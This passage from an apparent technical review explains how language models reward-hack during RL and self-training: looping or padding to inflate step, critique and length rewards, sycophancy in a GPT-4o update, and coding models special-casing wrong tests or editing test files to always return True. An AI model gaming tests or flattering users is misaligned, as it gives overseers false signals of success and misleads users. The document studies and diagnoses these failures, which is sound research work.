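This happened mostly because of how the scores were added up. Training credited each token with the total score of all the steps from that point on, so repeating a step raised the total as long as the repeat got a positive score. The KL penalty, with a λ of 0.001, was too weak to stop this. Even 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of one in a million, would lower the total by only about 0.28 points, less than a step with a score of 0.5 would add. Another copy of an earlier step would lower it by about 0.0002.

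Zhang and colleagues replaced the step scores with

step reward = log(1 − h)

where h is the estimated probability that the solution goes wrong at this step, given that all the earlier steps were correct. These rewards are never positive, and their sum is the log of the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct. Ten steps with an h of 0.05 add up to −0.51, and twenty add up to −1.03, so padding can only lower the total. The new reward avoided the loops, and the model solved 43.3% of the AIME problems from 2024, compared with 10.0% for the model trained with PRM.

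Changing the formula can also produce the opposite hack. When the researchers took logarithms of the PRM or PQM scores, the answers became very short and the model stopped checking its work. A reward of 1 − h had the same effect even though it rewards every additional step, so the sign of the reward doesn't fully determine whether answers get longer or shorter. Checking only for repetition would have missed all three failures.

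Reward hacking also led to repetition in a model trained to write critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers, explain their faults and say which was better. Part of the reward measured how well the model's critique matched a human one, at first using recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. Extra points can't lower recall, so the model wrote far too many, and its benchmark results got worse.

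They switched to the F1 score, which also takes into account precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With long enough training, this failed too. The model repeated identical critiques, its answers became excessively long, and the critique reward rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The critique reward required an F1 above 0.5, and repetition could lift a critique over that threshold. Suppose the human made four points and the model makes four, two of which match. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model repeats one matching point four more times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.6. The researchers responded by telling the scorer to check for repeated arguments first.

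Sometimes training directly rewards length. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts and gave a point for any answer between 150 and 400 tokens long. Some models padded their answers with line breaks or identical reasoning steps. This usually happened early in training, and it could cause a sudden collapse from which the model never recovered.

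The training method may explain why the collapse was permanent. It compared four answers to the same question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If all four are padding and earn the same reward, none is above average, so the model has nothing to learn from. To prevent this, Sinha and colleagues gave half a point to answers that reached 100 tokens, so that the model could lengthen its answers gradually, and no points to answers with more than five line breaks in a row.

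Such padding can be too short for a standard loop detector. The 30-gram rule that Pipis and colleagues used needs about 500 tokens to detect a repeated 25-token step, but answers longer than 400 tokens didn't earn the point.

### When the traces are faint

In Motwani and colleagues' story-writing experiments, reward hacking left weaker signs. In their baseline, a judge gave each story an absolute score using a fixed rubric of criteria. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Their own method added the criteria one at a time and had the judge compare stories in pairs.

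| Model | N-gram repetition score | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 11.51 | – |
| Fixed rubric | 13.58 | 57.5% |
| Rubric curriculum | 7.52 | 73.9% |

The fixed rubric raised repetition by about 18%, from 11.51 to 13.58, and the curriculum lowered it by 35%. This fits the idea that hacking increases repetition, but the judge still preferred the more repetitive stories to the original model's. A developer couldn't tell from the rise alone whether the model had become worse, because a change of that size might also come from a new style that repeats names and phrases on purpose, as good stories do.

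Some of the fixed-rubric stories also contained stray non-English tokens or symbols. In a published sample, a string of symbols interrupts a sentence about a reporter, and the story then continues normally. The string would barely change a repetition score, but a script that checks for unexpected characters would easily find it. Such a string is stronger evidence of a fault than a small rise in repetition because it contributes nothing to a story. It still wouldn't show what the fault is, since a software bug could produce the same string.

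A KL penalty discourages such symbols, since the reference model should assign them very low probability, but it also discourages new ways of telling a story. When Motwani and colleagues added one to their curriculum method, the method's win rate fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, no better than chance.

### Hacks that read well

Copying is one of the oldest reward hacks in language models, and the output still reads as normal prose. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise articles, using 60,000 human comparisons. The models became "smart copiers", in the paper's words, which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant opening text. OpenAI explains in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that it had asked the labelers only to ensure accuracy, but they preferred copied sentences. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect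 that some labelers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

The labelers even preferred these summaries to ones written by people, though not to those from a program that copied the article's first three sentences. No measure of fluency or repetition would have detected the copying, because people had written the copied sentences. Counting how much of each summary also appears in the article would have revealed it.

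The best-known fluent failure in a deployed product is probably the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. That May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

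This was a conflict between training signals as well as a case of reward hacking, since one signal favored agreeable answers and another restrained them. The text stayed coherent because the model could satisfy the stronger signal with well-written answers. OpenAI's offline evaluations and its tests with a small group of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy.

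Automatic rewards can also fail to detect reward hacking in fluent text. Wang and colleagues' critic models had to choose between two answers, so a guess would be right half the time. Even in existing models that the researchers had not trained, many correct verdicts came with flawed critiques: 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. The flawed critiques were readable, but they made false claims or focused on trivial faults and missed the main one. A reward for the verdict alone reinforces them as strongly as sound critiques. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, Wang and colleagues found very few correct answers with invalid reasoning.

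Code tests have a similar weakness. Suppose the tests for a function that recognises prime numbers use only 7, 10 and 13. A program that checks whether its input is 7 or 13 passes all three. The code is short, valid and not repetitive, so the developer would have to read it or run new tests to discover the trick.

Other fluent hacks repeat text across answers rather than within one. If a safety reward penalizes harmful answers and nothing rewards helpful ones, a model can score well by refusing every prompt with the same polite sentence. If a judge scores answers higher for a certain opening or a closing summary, the model can learn to use it as a template. A detector that checks one answer at a time will miss this repetition. A better check is to count how often the same long phrase appears in answers to unrelated prompts, and compare that with the model before training. Verbosity is harder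 to catch this way, since a padded explanation can use new words throughout.

### A reversed reward that kept its grammar

A software bug in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments shows that a model can learn the wrong goal without producing odd text. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. According to the researchers, this alone would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty. The model therefore learned to write in a negative tone while its language stayed natural.

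Two sign changes are easier to follow as equations. The intended reward was

score − λ · KL

Reversing the whole expression gives

−score + λ · KL

which pays the model for moving away from normal text. This objective is highest when the model always writes one particular text, and the best choice is one with a low score that the reference model finds extremely unlikely. The continuations in these experiments were 24 tokens long. With a λ of 0.1, tokens at one in a million would earn about 28 points more than tokens at one in ten, which could easily outweigh any difference in sentiment. Reversing the penalty as well gives

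−score − λ · KL

The best model now gives each text a probability proportional to p_ref · exp(−score ÷ λ). The reference model favours readable text as strongly as before, and only the preference among readable texts has reversed.

Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The paper describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

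A check for gibberish would probably have caught a single sign error. But there were two, so the KL penalty still worked normally and the text stayed fluent. Reading a single sample would have revealed the fault early, as would plotting the reward model's original score, before the faulty line of code, because that score was falling.

### Which rewards leave visible traces

Visible hacks are most likely when a reward adds up points for parts of an answer, such as scores for steps, matching critiques or length. Repetition is then the easiest way to produce more parts, and the KL penalty does little to prevent it. Gibberish and stray symbols are more likely when the scorer doesn't measure coherence, as with the sentiment classifier, and the penalty is too weak to keep the text coherent. But when a person or a capable judge reads the whole answer, broken text usually lowers the score, so the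 hacks that remain tend to be fluent.

A reward for a correct final answer normally discourages loops, because a model stuck in a loop never gives its answer. If a model trained with this reward starts to loop, a hard step or a technical fault is a more likely cause than reward hacking. Reward hacking becomes more likely if the developer adds a bonus for length or intermediate steps.

Reinforcement learning often samples several answers to each prompt, so a developer can test this more directly by comparing the scores of looping and normal answers to the same prompt. If three looping answers average 0.9 and five normal ones average 0.6, and the pattern holds across many prompts, the reward favors loops. If the loops score lower, training is already discouraging them and something else is causing them. The developer has to make this comparison early, because once nearly every answer loops,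 too few normal ones are left to compare.

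## What do truncated and runaway answers reveal?

A reward for a correct final answer discourages loops, but it also penalises sound reasoning that is cut off before it finishes. Developers cap the length of rollouts to save compute, and when the cap truncates an answer, the answer checker finds no result and returns its lowest score. Under an 8,000-token limit, a correct solution that needs 9,000 tokens gets the same score as a wrong one.

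### How a length limit becomes a conflicting signal

Suppose a model can tackle a problem with a long method or a quick guess. The long method is right 80% of the time when it finishes, but it finishes within the length limit only 60% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The guess always finishes and is right half the time, so its average reward is 0.50. Training therefore favours the guess, even though the long method is more accurate when it finishes. If a higher limit let the long method finish more than 62.5% of the time, training would favour the long method.

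The reward now depends on both length and correctness, which conflict mainly on hard problems. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) used this effect to shorten the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768 improved token efficiency by 71%, but accuracy on AIME fell by 4.1 points. More than 75% of the AIME answers exceeded the new limit, compared with 15% on the easier MATH500 problems.

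Such a drop can be temporary. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that began reinforcement learning with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Its average answer shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. After a second stage with a limit of 16,000, its accuracy reached 56.7%, while a model that had skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8%. The developers suspect that the model learned to reason more compactly under the tight limit.

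### Masking and penalising overlong answers

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, treat the punishment of truncated answers as noise in the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so when a sound solution is cut off at the length limit, every step in it becomes less likely. When truncated answers were masked so that they no longer affected the updates, training became more stable and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 36.

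They later added a gradual penalty for answers between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens long:

penalty = (16,384 − length) ÷ 4,096

A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. After the penalty, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and one at the upper limit scores 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer. Adding the penalty raised the run's score from 38 to 41, but the run already included other changes, so the gain doesn't show how well the penalty would work alone.

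Later tests suggest that the benefit of masking depends on the token limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compared training with and without masking at four limits. At 8,000 tokens, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of answers, masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without masking did better, scoring 63.5% against 62.3% on AIME 2025 and 48.0% against 45.1% on a coding benchmark. It had also learned to write more concisely.

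*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found that masking helped at 8,000 tokens and did little at 20,000, and attributed the difference to the kind of answers being truncated. Many of those cut off at 20,000 tokens were repetitive or failed to end, while more of those cut off at 8,000 were long but coherent. Penalising truncation is therefore mostly noise when the limit is low, but when the limit is high it often correctly penalises degenerate answers.

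Masking also removes the incentive to finish. On CountDown, a number puzzle, *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from either masking or the gradual penalty. Masking produced the longest answers, probably because overlong ones were no longer penalized.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show what can go wrong. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict an answer's reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. If masking removes truncated answers from the training of both networks, and the critic is accurate, the model no longer maximises its average reward. It maximises

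average reward among finished answers

By this measure, the long method in the example scores 0.80 and the guess scores 0.50, so training would favour the better method. But a third method that finishes only 10% of the time, and is right in 90% of those cases, would beat both while solving only 9% of the problems.

When Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems and masked truncated answers for both the model and the critic, the reward among finished answers rose while the truncation rate approached 100%. Without masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Masking truncated answers for the model but keeping them for the critic worked best of the three options. Suppose the model uses a long method and a guess equally often, and a critic trained on all answers predicts a reward of 0.49. Finished answers average 0.61, so finishing earns an advantage of about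 0.12. If the critic were trained only on finished answers, it would predict 0.61 and finishing would earn no advantage. Even so, two of three runs with this partial masking collapsed, and the researchers had to change the critic further to keep training stable.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) had already described a similar split. With one form of masking, overall training accuracy fell while accuracy among finished answers kept rising. This pattern should make a developer suspect the masking, but it isn't conclusive. If answers to hard problems grow longer for some other reason, only the easy problems still get finished answers, and accuracy among those rises automatically. Comparing accuracy problem by problem would help rule this out.

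A compromise is to mask only some truncated answers. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), masking all of them made answers grow quickly towards the limit, and performance peaked early, then declined. Masking a fixed share was more stable. The method never masks an answer whose last 128 tokens repeat the previous 128, so that loops are still penalized. Applied literally, however, this test misses an exact loop of 50 tokens, because 128 is not a multiple of 50.

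The truncation rate alone can't show whether the length limit is too tight or the answers are broken. To find out, a developer can let a sample of truncated answers continue under a much higher limit. If most reach a correct result, the original limit is adding noise to the reward. If they loop or ramble, the problem isn't the limit and may be training that never scored the end-of-sequence token. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) found this gap in one model's pretraining.

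### How averaging the loss biases length

Answers can also grow because of how the training code averages the loss. GRPO originally averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so every answer had the same total weight and each token in a long answer had less. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −1/1,000 in an answer of 1,000 tokens, but only −1/10,000 in one of 10,000. A token that starts a loop in the longer answer is therefore penalised a tenth as much as it would be in the shorter one. Among correct answers, tokens in short ones are reinforced more strongly, so training favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

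Yu and colleagues noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish or repeated words. They blamed an unhealthy growth in length and entropy on averaging the loss within each answer first, which gave tokens in long answers less weight. They switched to averaging over all tokens in the batch, which weighted every token equally. The AIME score rose only from 41 to 42, but answer length grew in a healthier way.

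Averaging over tokens also has a drawback, because it gives long answers more influence. Suppose the limit cuts off 4 of 16 answers at 16,000 tokens and the other 12 have 1,000 tokens each. Averaging over answers gives the truncated ones 25% of the weight, while averaging over tokens gives them 84%. If their reasoning is sound but they count as wrong, averaging over tokens amplifies the noise. In the experiments of *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, averaging over tokens worked better for base models, while averaging over answers worked better for instruction-tuned models in most settings.

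If wrong answers to a fixed set of problems keep getting longer and correct ones don't, length bias is a plausible cause. But a model that tries more approaches before giving up would produce the same pattern. Only a second run with the loss averaged the other way would distinguish the two explanations.

### Sudden growth in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation replaces the answer checker with a teacher, a stronger model that scores every token. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes how probable it finds each token, and the token's advantage is

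log p(teacher) − log p(student)

Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. Unlike SFT on the teacher's answers, this method corrects the student on text the student writes, including its mistakes.

Luo and colleagues tried this method with three student-teacher pairs on 13,000 mathematics problems. At first accuracy improved, there was almost no repetition, and the truncation rate held steady, at about 23% for the larger student. Then, within about 30 training steps, nearly every rollout began to hit the length limit. The share that the zlib test flagged as repetitive jumped from almost zero to between 30% and 60%, and accuracy on separate test problems fell sharply at nearly the same step. This happened with all three pairs.

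Neither the teacher nor the loss had changed. The likely cause is that the teacher, like most language models, gives a high probability to a loop continuing once the loop is in its context. Suppose the student gives the next token of a loop a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.98. The token's advantage is log 0.98 − log 0.90, or about 0.09, so training raises the student's probability of continuing the loop even further.

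This also helps explain why the change is so abrupt. Repetitive tokens had larger advantages from the start, but they were rare. After the collapse, they made up roughly 30% of all tokens and had an average advantage about four to nine times that of the rest, which gives them an estimated 63% to 79% of the total advantage. At 1% of tokens, the same ratio would give them only 4% to 8%. Every update that favours loops leads to more loops in the next batch, so their influence grows quickly once they become common.

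Luo and colleagues propose two remedies, a KL penalty and mixing in complete, correct solutions. For each problem, the student trains on four of its own answers and, by SFT, on one good solution. With one teacher, the small student's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 28.0% with plain distillation, 29.7% with the KL penalty and 35.7% with both remedies. The KL penalty's small effect makes sense, since it barely penalizes continuing a loop. The larger gain from both remedies is harder to interpret, because the added solutions could raise accuracy even without preventing loops. But the two remedies together did prevent the sudden jump. Truncation and repetition stayed flat throughout with one teacher and rose only slightly near the end with another.

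When truncation and repetition jump together in this kind of training, the scores most likely reward loops. This is closer to reward hacking than to a conflict between targets, and cleaning the problem set probably wouldn't fix it. The two rates can still differ, because the zlib test misses loops that start late and answers that run on without repeating.

### Rewards for short or confident answers

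A falling truncation rate can look like progress even when the reward doesn't measure correctness at all. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, trained four models with rewards that used no answer labels. One reward simply penalised length:

reward = −length ÷ maximum length

The other was minus the sum of the entropies of all next-token predictions, which favours short, confident answers. The researchers used GRPO with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and no KL penalty.

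Both rewards improved accuracy at first. Under the length penalty, Qwen3-8B went from 1.25% to 42.9% on AIME 2024, while its truncation rate fell from 98.3% to 47.1%. Since a truncated answer counted as a failure, the published figures also give the accuracy among finished answers:

| Model, trained with the length penalty | Finished answers | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
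| Qwen3-8B | 2% → 53% | 1% → 43% | 75% → 81% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3% → 44% | 2% → 25% | 57% → 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% → 26% | 14% → 22% | 87% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% → 76% | 5% → 8% | 7% → 10% |

Accuracy among finished answers changed little, so most of the improvement came from finishing more often. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy before training is based on only four finished answers out of 240. The models may also be finishing answers to harder problems after training, so the table can't rule out some improvement in reasoning.

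The improvement didn't last. In a separate run with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model cut its average answer from 11,310 tokens to 8,015 over 65 steps, with accuracy steady at about 25%. The average then fell to 954 tokens by step 90, with 8% accuracy, and to 5 tokens by step 120, with zero accuracy. At step 125, the model wrote nothing. This is policy collapse, but it is also the best possible result under the reward, because an empty answer has no length to penalise.

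The pressure to shorten answers doesn't weaken as they get shorter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two, the shorter answer has an advantage of 1 and the longer one −1, whether they are 3,000 and 4,000 tokens long or 10 and 12.

Stronger models generally collapsed later. Averaging the loss over all tokens didn't prevent the collapse: Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 2% to 39%, then fell to zero 15 steps later. Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the length rewards among the answers in each batch, so that a short answer no longer earned more than a long one. Accuracy still rose for a while before collapsing. The early gain therefore can't be due only to rewarding better answers, and the researchers don't attribute it to the reward alone.

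A rise in accuracy as truncation falls is good evidence that the length limit had been lowering the model's accuracy. It is weak evidence of better reasoning and little evidence that the reward is safe to optimise further. To catch the later collapse, a developer has to watch for answers that become too short.

### Premature stops

Length penalties are one cause of premature stops, but a single kind of training can produce both premature stops and loops. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) studies a variant of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also sees the reference solution. Some answers stopped before the reasoning was complete, and others repeated themselves and ran on too long. A length penalty would shorten the overlong answers but could cause more premature stops. The paper's method instead trains the student to match the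 teacher on whether to continue, and separately lowers the probability of repetitive continuations in failed answers.

Short training targets can also teach a model to stop too soon. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose target answers included explanations but no separate reasoning. These targets conflicted with the models' earlier training, which had taught them to reason in a marked block before answering. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing any valid reasoning on chemistry, yet their accuracy there rose to between 50% and 57%, so the fine-tuning would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the final answers.

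The damage also spread to mathematics. In one setting, Qwen3-8B produced valid reasoning for only 60% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Its accuracy was 80% overall but 98% when the reasoning was valid, so the model could still reason well but did so less often. Leaving the empty reasoning block out of the loss largely prevented the problem for this model.

Olmo-3-7B failed differently, often starting its reasoning without closing the block. On GSM8K, most of these answers ended before the length limit. The missing reasoning in the targets can't fully explain this, because training on reasoning written by GPT-5-mini made the problem worse, and only 22% of the model's GSM8K answers then had valid reasoning. Twist and colleagues count all unclosed reasoning as truncated, whether the limit or the model ended the answer. A developer who uses that measure also needs to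 record why each answer ended, since a higher limit wouldn't help a model that stops by itself.

Rewards can also encourage a model to stop too soon. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that draws an image, checks it, and then either edits it or declares it done. In the main version, declaring a wrong image done lost the model 0.5 points and declaring a correct one done earned no bonus, so stopping was worthwhile only if the model was certain. A second version added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one, which made stopping worthwhile at 50% confidence. This version declared 112 wrong images done, which made up all but four of its final failures, and accuracy fell from 82% to 79%. Both versions started from the same model and used the same prompts and random seed, so the change in reward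 is the likely cause, but one run of each can't show how large the effect usually is.

A text model with a similar reward could stop after a complete, well-formed answer that it had not checked. Length alone wouldn't distinguish this from a concise answer. One test is to block the end-of-sequence token where the model stopped and let it continue. If many wrong answers become correct, the model probably stopped too soon. Running the same test on the model from before fine-tuning would show how much of that gain comes from letting any model write more.

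## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on its own reward-filtered answers?

Developers can also use a reward without reinforcement learning. In reward-filtered SFT, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, they sample answers from a model, keep those that score well and fine-tune the model on them. The filter removes most looping or truncated answers, so the kept data looks clean, but it still contains fluent reward hacks, and training on these makes them more common.

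In each round, the developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with a program or a reward model, discards the low scorers and runs ordinary SFT on the rest. The new model can then supply the answers for another round. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the method often comes close to stronger reinforcement learning baselines. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, describes a large-scale version. Its developers sampled from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, filtered the answers down to about a million reasoning examples, and used them to retrain a checkpoint from before that stage. This discards the old model's weights, but the retrained model relearns any habit that survives the filter. One filter favoured questions on which the sampled answers agreed, so a hack that always gives the same result would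 pass it.

### What the filter does to the mixture

If training reproduces the kept answers perfectly, each kind of answer changes its share according to

new share = old share × chance of passing ÷ overall pass rate

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are hacks that always pass, 85% are honest answers that pass half the time, and 5% are loops that never pass. The overall pass rate is 0.10 + 0.425 = 52.5%, so after one round the hacks have a share of 0.10 ÷ 0.525, or 19%. Two more rounds give these figures:

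| Model | Hacks | Honest answers | Loops | Pass rate | Honest answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 85% | 5% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| After round 1 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| After round 2 | 32% | 68% | 0% | 66% | 34% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 52% | 0% | 74% | 26% |

The filter removes loops in one round, but it makes hacks more common in every round. Hacks pass twice as often as honest answers, so the ratio of hacks to honest answers doubles each time. A developer who watched the loop rate and the pass rate would see steady improvement while the share of honest successes fell from 42.5% to 26%.

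*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) derives a general version of this rule for models that train on outputs users have picked. Over many rounds, the model converges on the outputs with the highest reward and loses its diversity. When users choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of filtering have the same effect as one optimal run of RLHF with a KL penalty weight of 1/t. Each extra round therefore acts like a weaker penalty and lets the model move further from the original, even when the training settings stay the same.

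Picking one answer out of K can raise an answer's probability at most K-fold per round, so the model changes less when K is small. If a developer keeps the best of four answers and hacks always score highest, a 10% share of hacks grows to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, in one round.

Besides a perfect fit, the worked example makes several assumptions, including that honest answers keep passing half the time. If every round used the same problems and a consistent checker, then after the first round a perfectly fitted model would give only passing answers, and hacks would stay at 19%. With new problems in each round, some honest answers would fail again, and the share of hacks would keep rising.

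The example also treats all problems alike. With the same starting shares, hacks would make up 54% of the kept answers on a problem where honest answers pass 10% of the time, and 12% on one where honest answers pass 90% of the time. Hacks should therefore spread fastest on hard problems, where most models also loop most often.

Some looping answers may pass the filter. If the checker accepts the first boxed result and ignores what follows, an answer that loops only after that result stays in the training data. Phi-4-reasoning's answers often looped this way.

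### Do hacks spread in practice?

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily hacks get through a filter, though the answers came from a teacher model instead of the model being trained. The task is an arithmetic puzzle with two files, one for the solution and one for the test that checks it. The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 attempts. When it couldn't find a solution, it occasionally cheated, for instance by making the test always return "True". The researchers kept the 15,599 attempts that passed, about 1.2% of which were hacks.

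Nearly all attempts passed, so the filter can't have raised the share of hacks by much, but it failed to remove them. Models fine-tuned on this data still hacked at a rate near zero, so a check at that point would have found little. In later reinforcement learning, most of them began to hack within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a hacking rate of 96%. Without the fine-tuning, the same model hadn't learned to hack. In smaller models, raising the share of hacks in a fixed amount of data generally made hacking start earlier, which suggests that the hacks were responsible rather than fine-tuning itself. Llama-3.1-8B never began to hack. Counting degenerate outputs would not have revealed the edited test files at any stage.

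*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the most direct test of a reward filter on a model's own answers. It studied methods that train a model to agree with itself. The researchers first fine-tuned models to have one of four faults: reward hacking, sycophancy, reliance on a spurious correlation, or emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow kind of harmful data). Each model then answered new prompts, and the researchers selected or altered the answers using a rule specific to each method and trained the model on the result. They compared how often each model showed its fault before and after this last step.

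In one ablation, an independent reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and the faulty model trained on the best one. In another, it trained on a single greedy answer per prompt, with no selection at all. Each covered four models with five random seeds:

| Fault | Runs in which it fell, with reward model | Mean change (points) | Runs in which it fell, no selection | Mean change (points) |
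|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 cases, the opposite of the worked example, though this result is not statistically significant. It probably fell because this filter didn't favour hacks. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring answer makes a fault more common if the fault becomes more frequent as scores rise, and less common if it becomes rarer. When they measured this relationship for their other selection methods, it was mostly weak. In one case, the share of hacks stayed between 47% and 56% across score bands. A general reward model also differs from the test a hack is designed to beat, which the hack always passes.

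The fall in hacking must then come mainly from something other than selection, and the results without selection support this. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, training on one random answer per prompt cut a 23% hacking rate by 17 points. Training should change nothing if the model perfectly fits its own unfiltered answers, so the drop is evidence against assuming a perfect fit. The researchers attribute the drop to a difference between the model's usual answers and the ones it trains on, but say the cause is not yet fully explained.

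Sycophancy became slightly more common with the filter. The results for hacking also reversed in larger models. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, using selection methods other than the external reward model, hacking rose every time, by 23 points on average. This evidence is weaker because there was only one seed per setting.

The study reports misaligned behaviour and benchmark scores, but these don't show whether loops became rarer or more common. It mentions hacks that repeated the same question to inflate a count. A filter based on such a count would keep the repetitive answers because they score well.

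### Clean answers sampled under a different prompt

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can make it more inclined to hack, even when a filter has removed every hack from those answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one, and 28% of its answers did so. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones without hacks, used a judge model to remove any hacks they had missed, and then inspected the data by hand. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 answers without the system prompt.

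The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the system prompt stayed in the training data, hacking fell. The filtering rule needs only a small change to cover this case:

new probability under the plain prompt ∝ old probability under the hack-encouraging prompt × chance of passing

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The filter can reject every hack, but the remaining answers still come from a model that was told to hack. Half of their reasoning traces mentioned the tests, and in 32% of them the model said it intended to pass the tests. The trained model may have learned this way of thinking from answers whose final code contained no hack.

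The effect depends on how much the model hacked before fine-tuning. The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. In all three models, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that their hack-free data produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. However, the ordinary training kept the system prompt, and a model can learn from such data to hack only on request, which makes the result less striking. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses this effect on purpose. It fine-tuned a Qwen 2 base model with 7 billion parameters entirely on reward hacks, with a prompt instruction that encouraged hacking. With two of the four instructions tested, the model did better than before the training. The paper suggests that the model still learned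 correct syntax and how to follow instructions, while the prompt kept hacking from becoming a habit.

The perfect-labels experiment shows little sign of degeneration, but it also provides little evidence about it. The researchers counted hacks and suspicious reasoning, not broken text. They published ten randomly chosen training answers, all of which are fluent and end with a complete function. If a quarter of the training answers had been degenerate, a random sample of ten would still contain none of them about 6% of the time. These are also the answers the model trained on, so they can't show how it wrote after training.

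### When self-training continues for several rounds

Ferbach and colleagues assume that each new model reproduces its training data exactly. Small errors in that reproduction can add up over several rounds, and broken text can return even though the filter should exclude it.

Reusing one random seed to sample the answers can make a model's outputs repetitive. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) had eight base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters continue 4,200 prompts. For each model, they kept 2,100 of the texts using a quality filter, trained a fresh copy of the model on them, and repeated the process. With one fixed random seed, the share of distinct four-word phrases across StableLM-2-1.6B's texts fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. In a second run, where each text had its own seed, the share stayed above 0.99.

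The sampling software, vLLM, draws a random number x for each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to x. With a shared seed, every text gets the same draws at the same position. A token with probability p then wins with probability

exp(−x · (1 − p) ÷ p)

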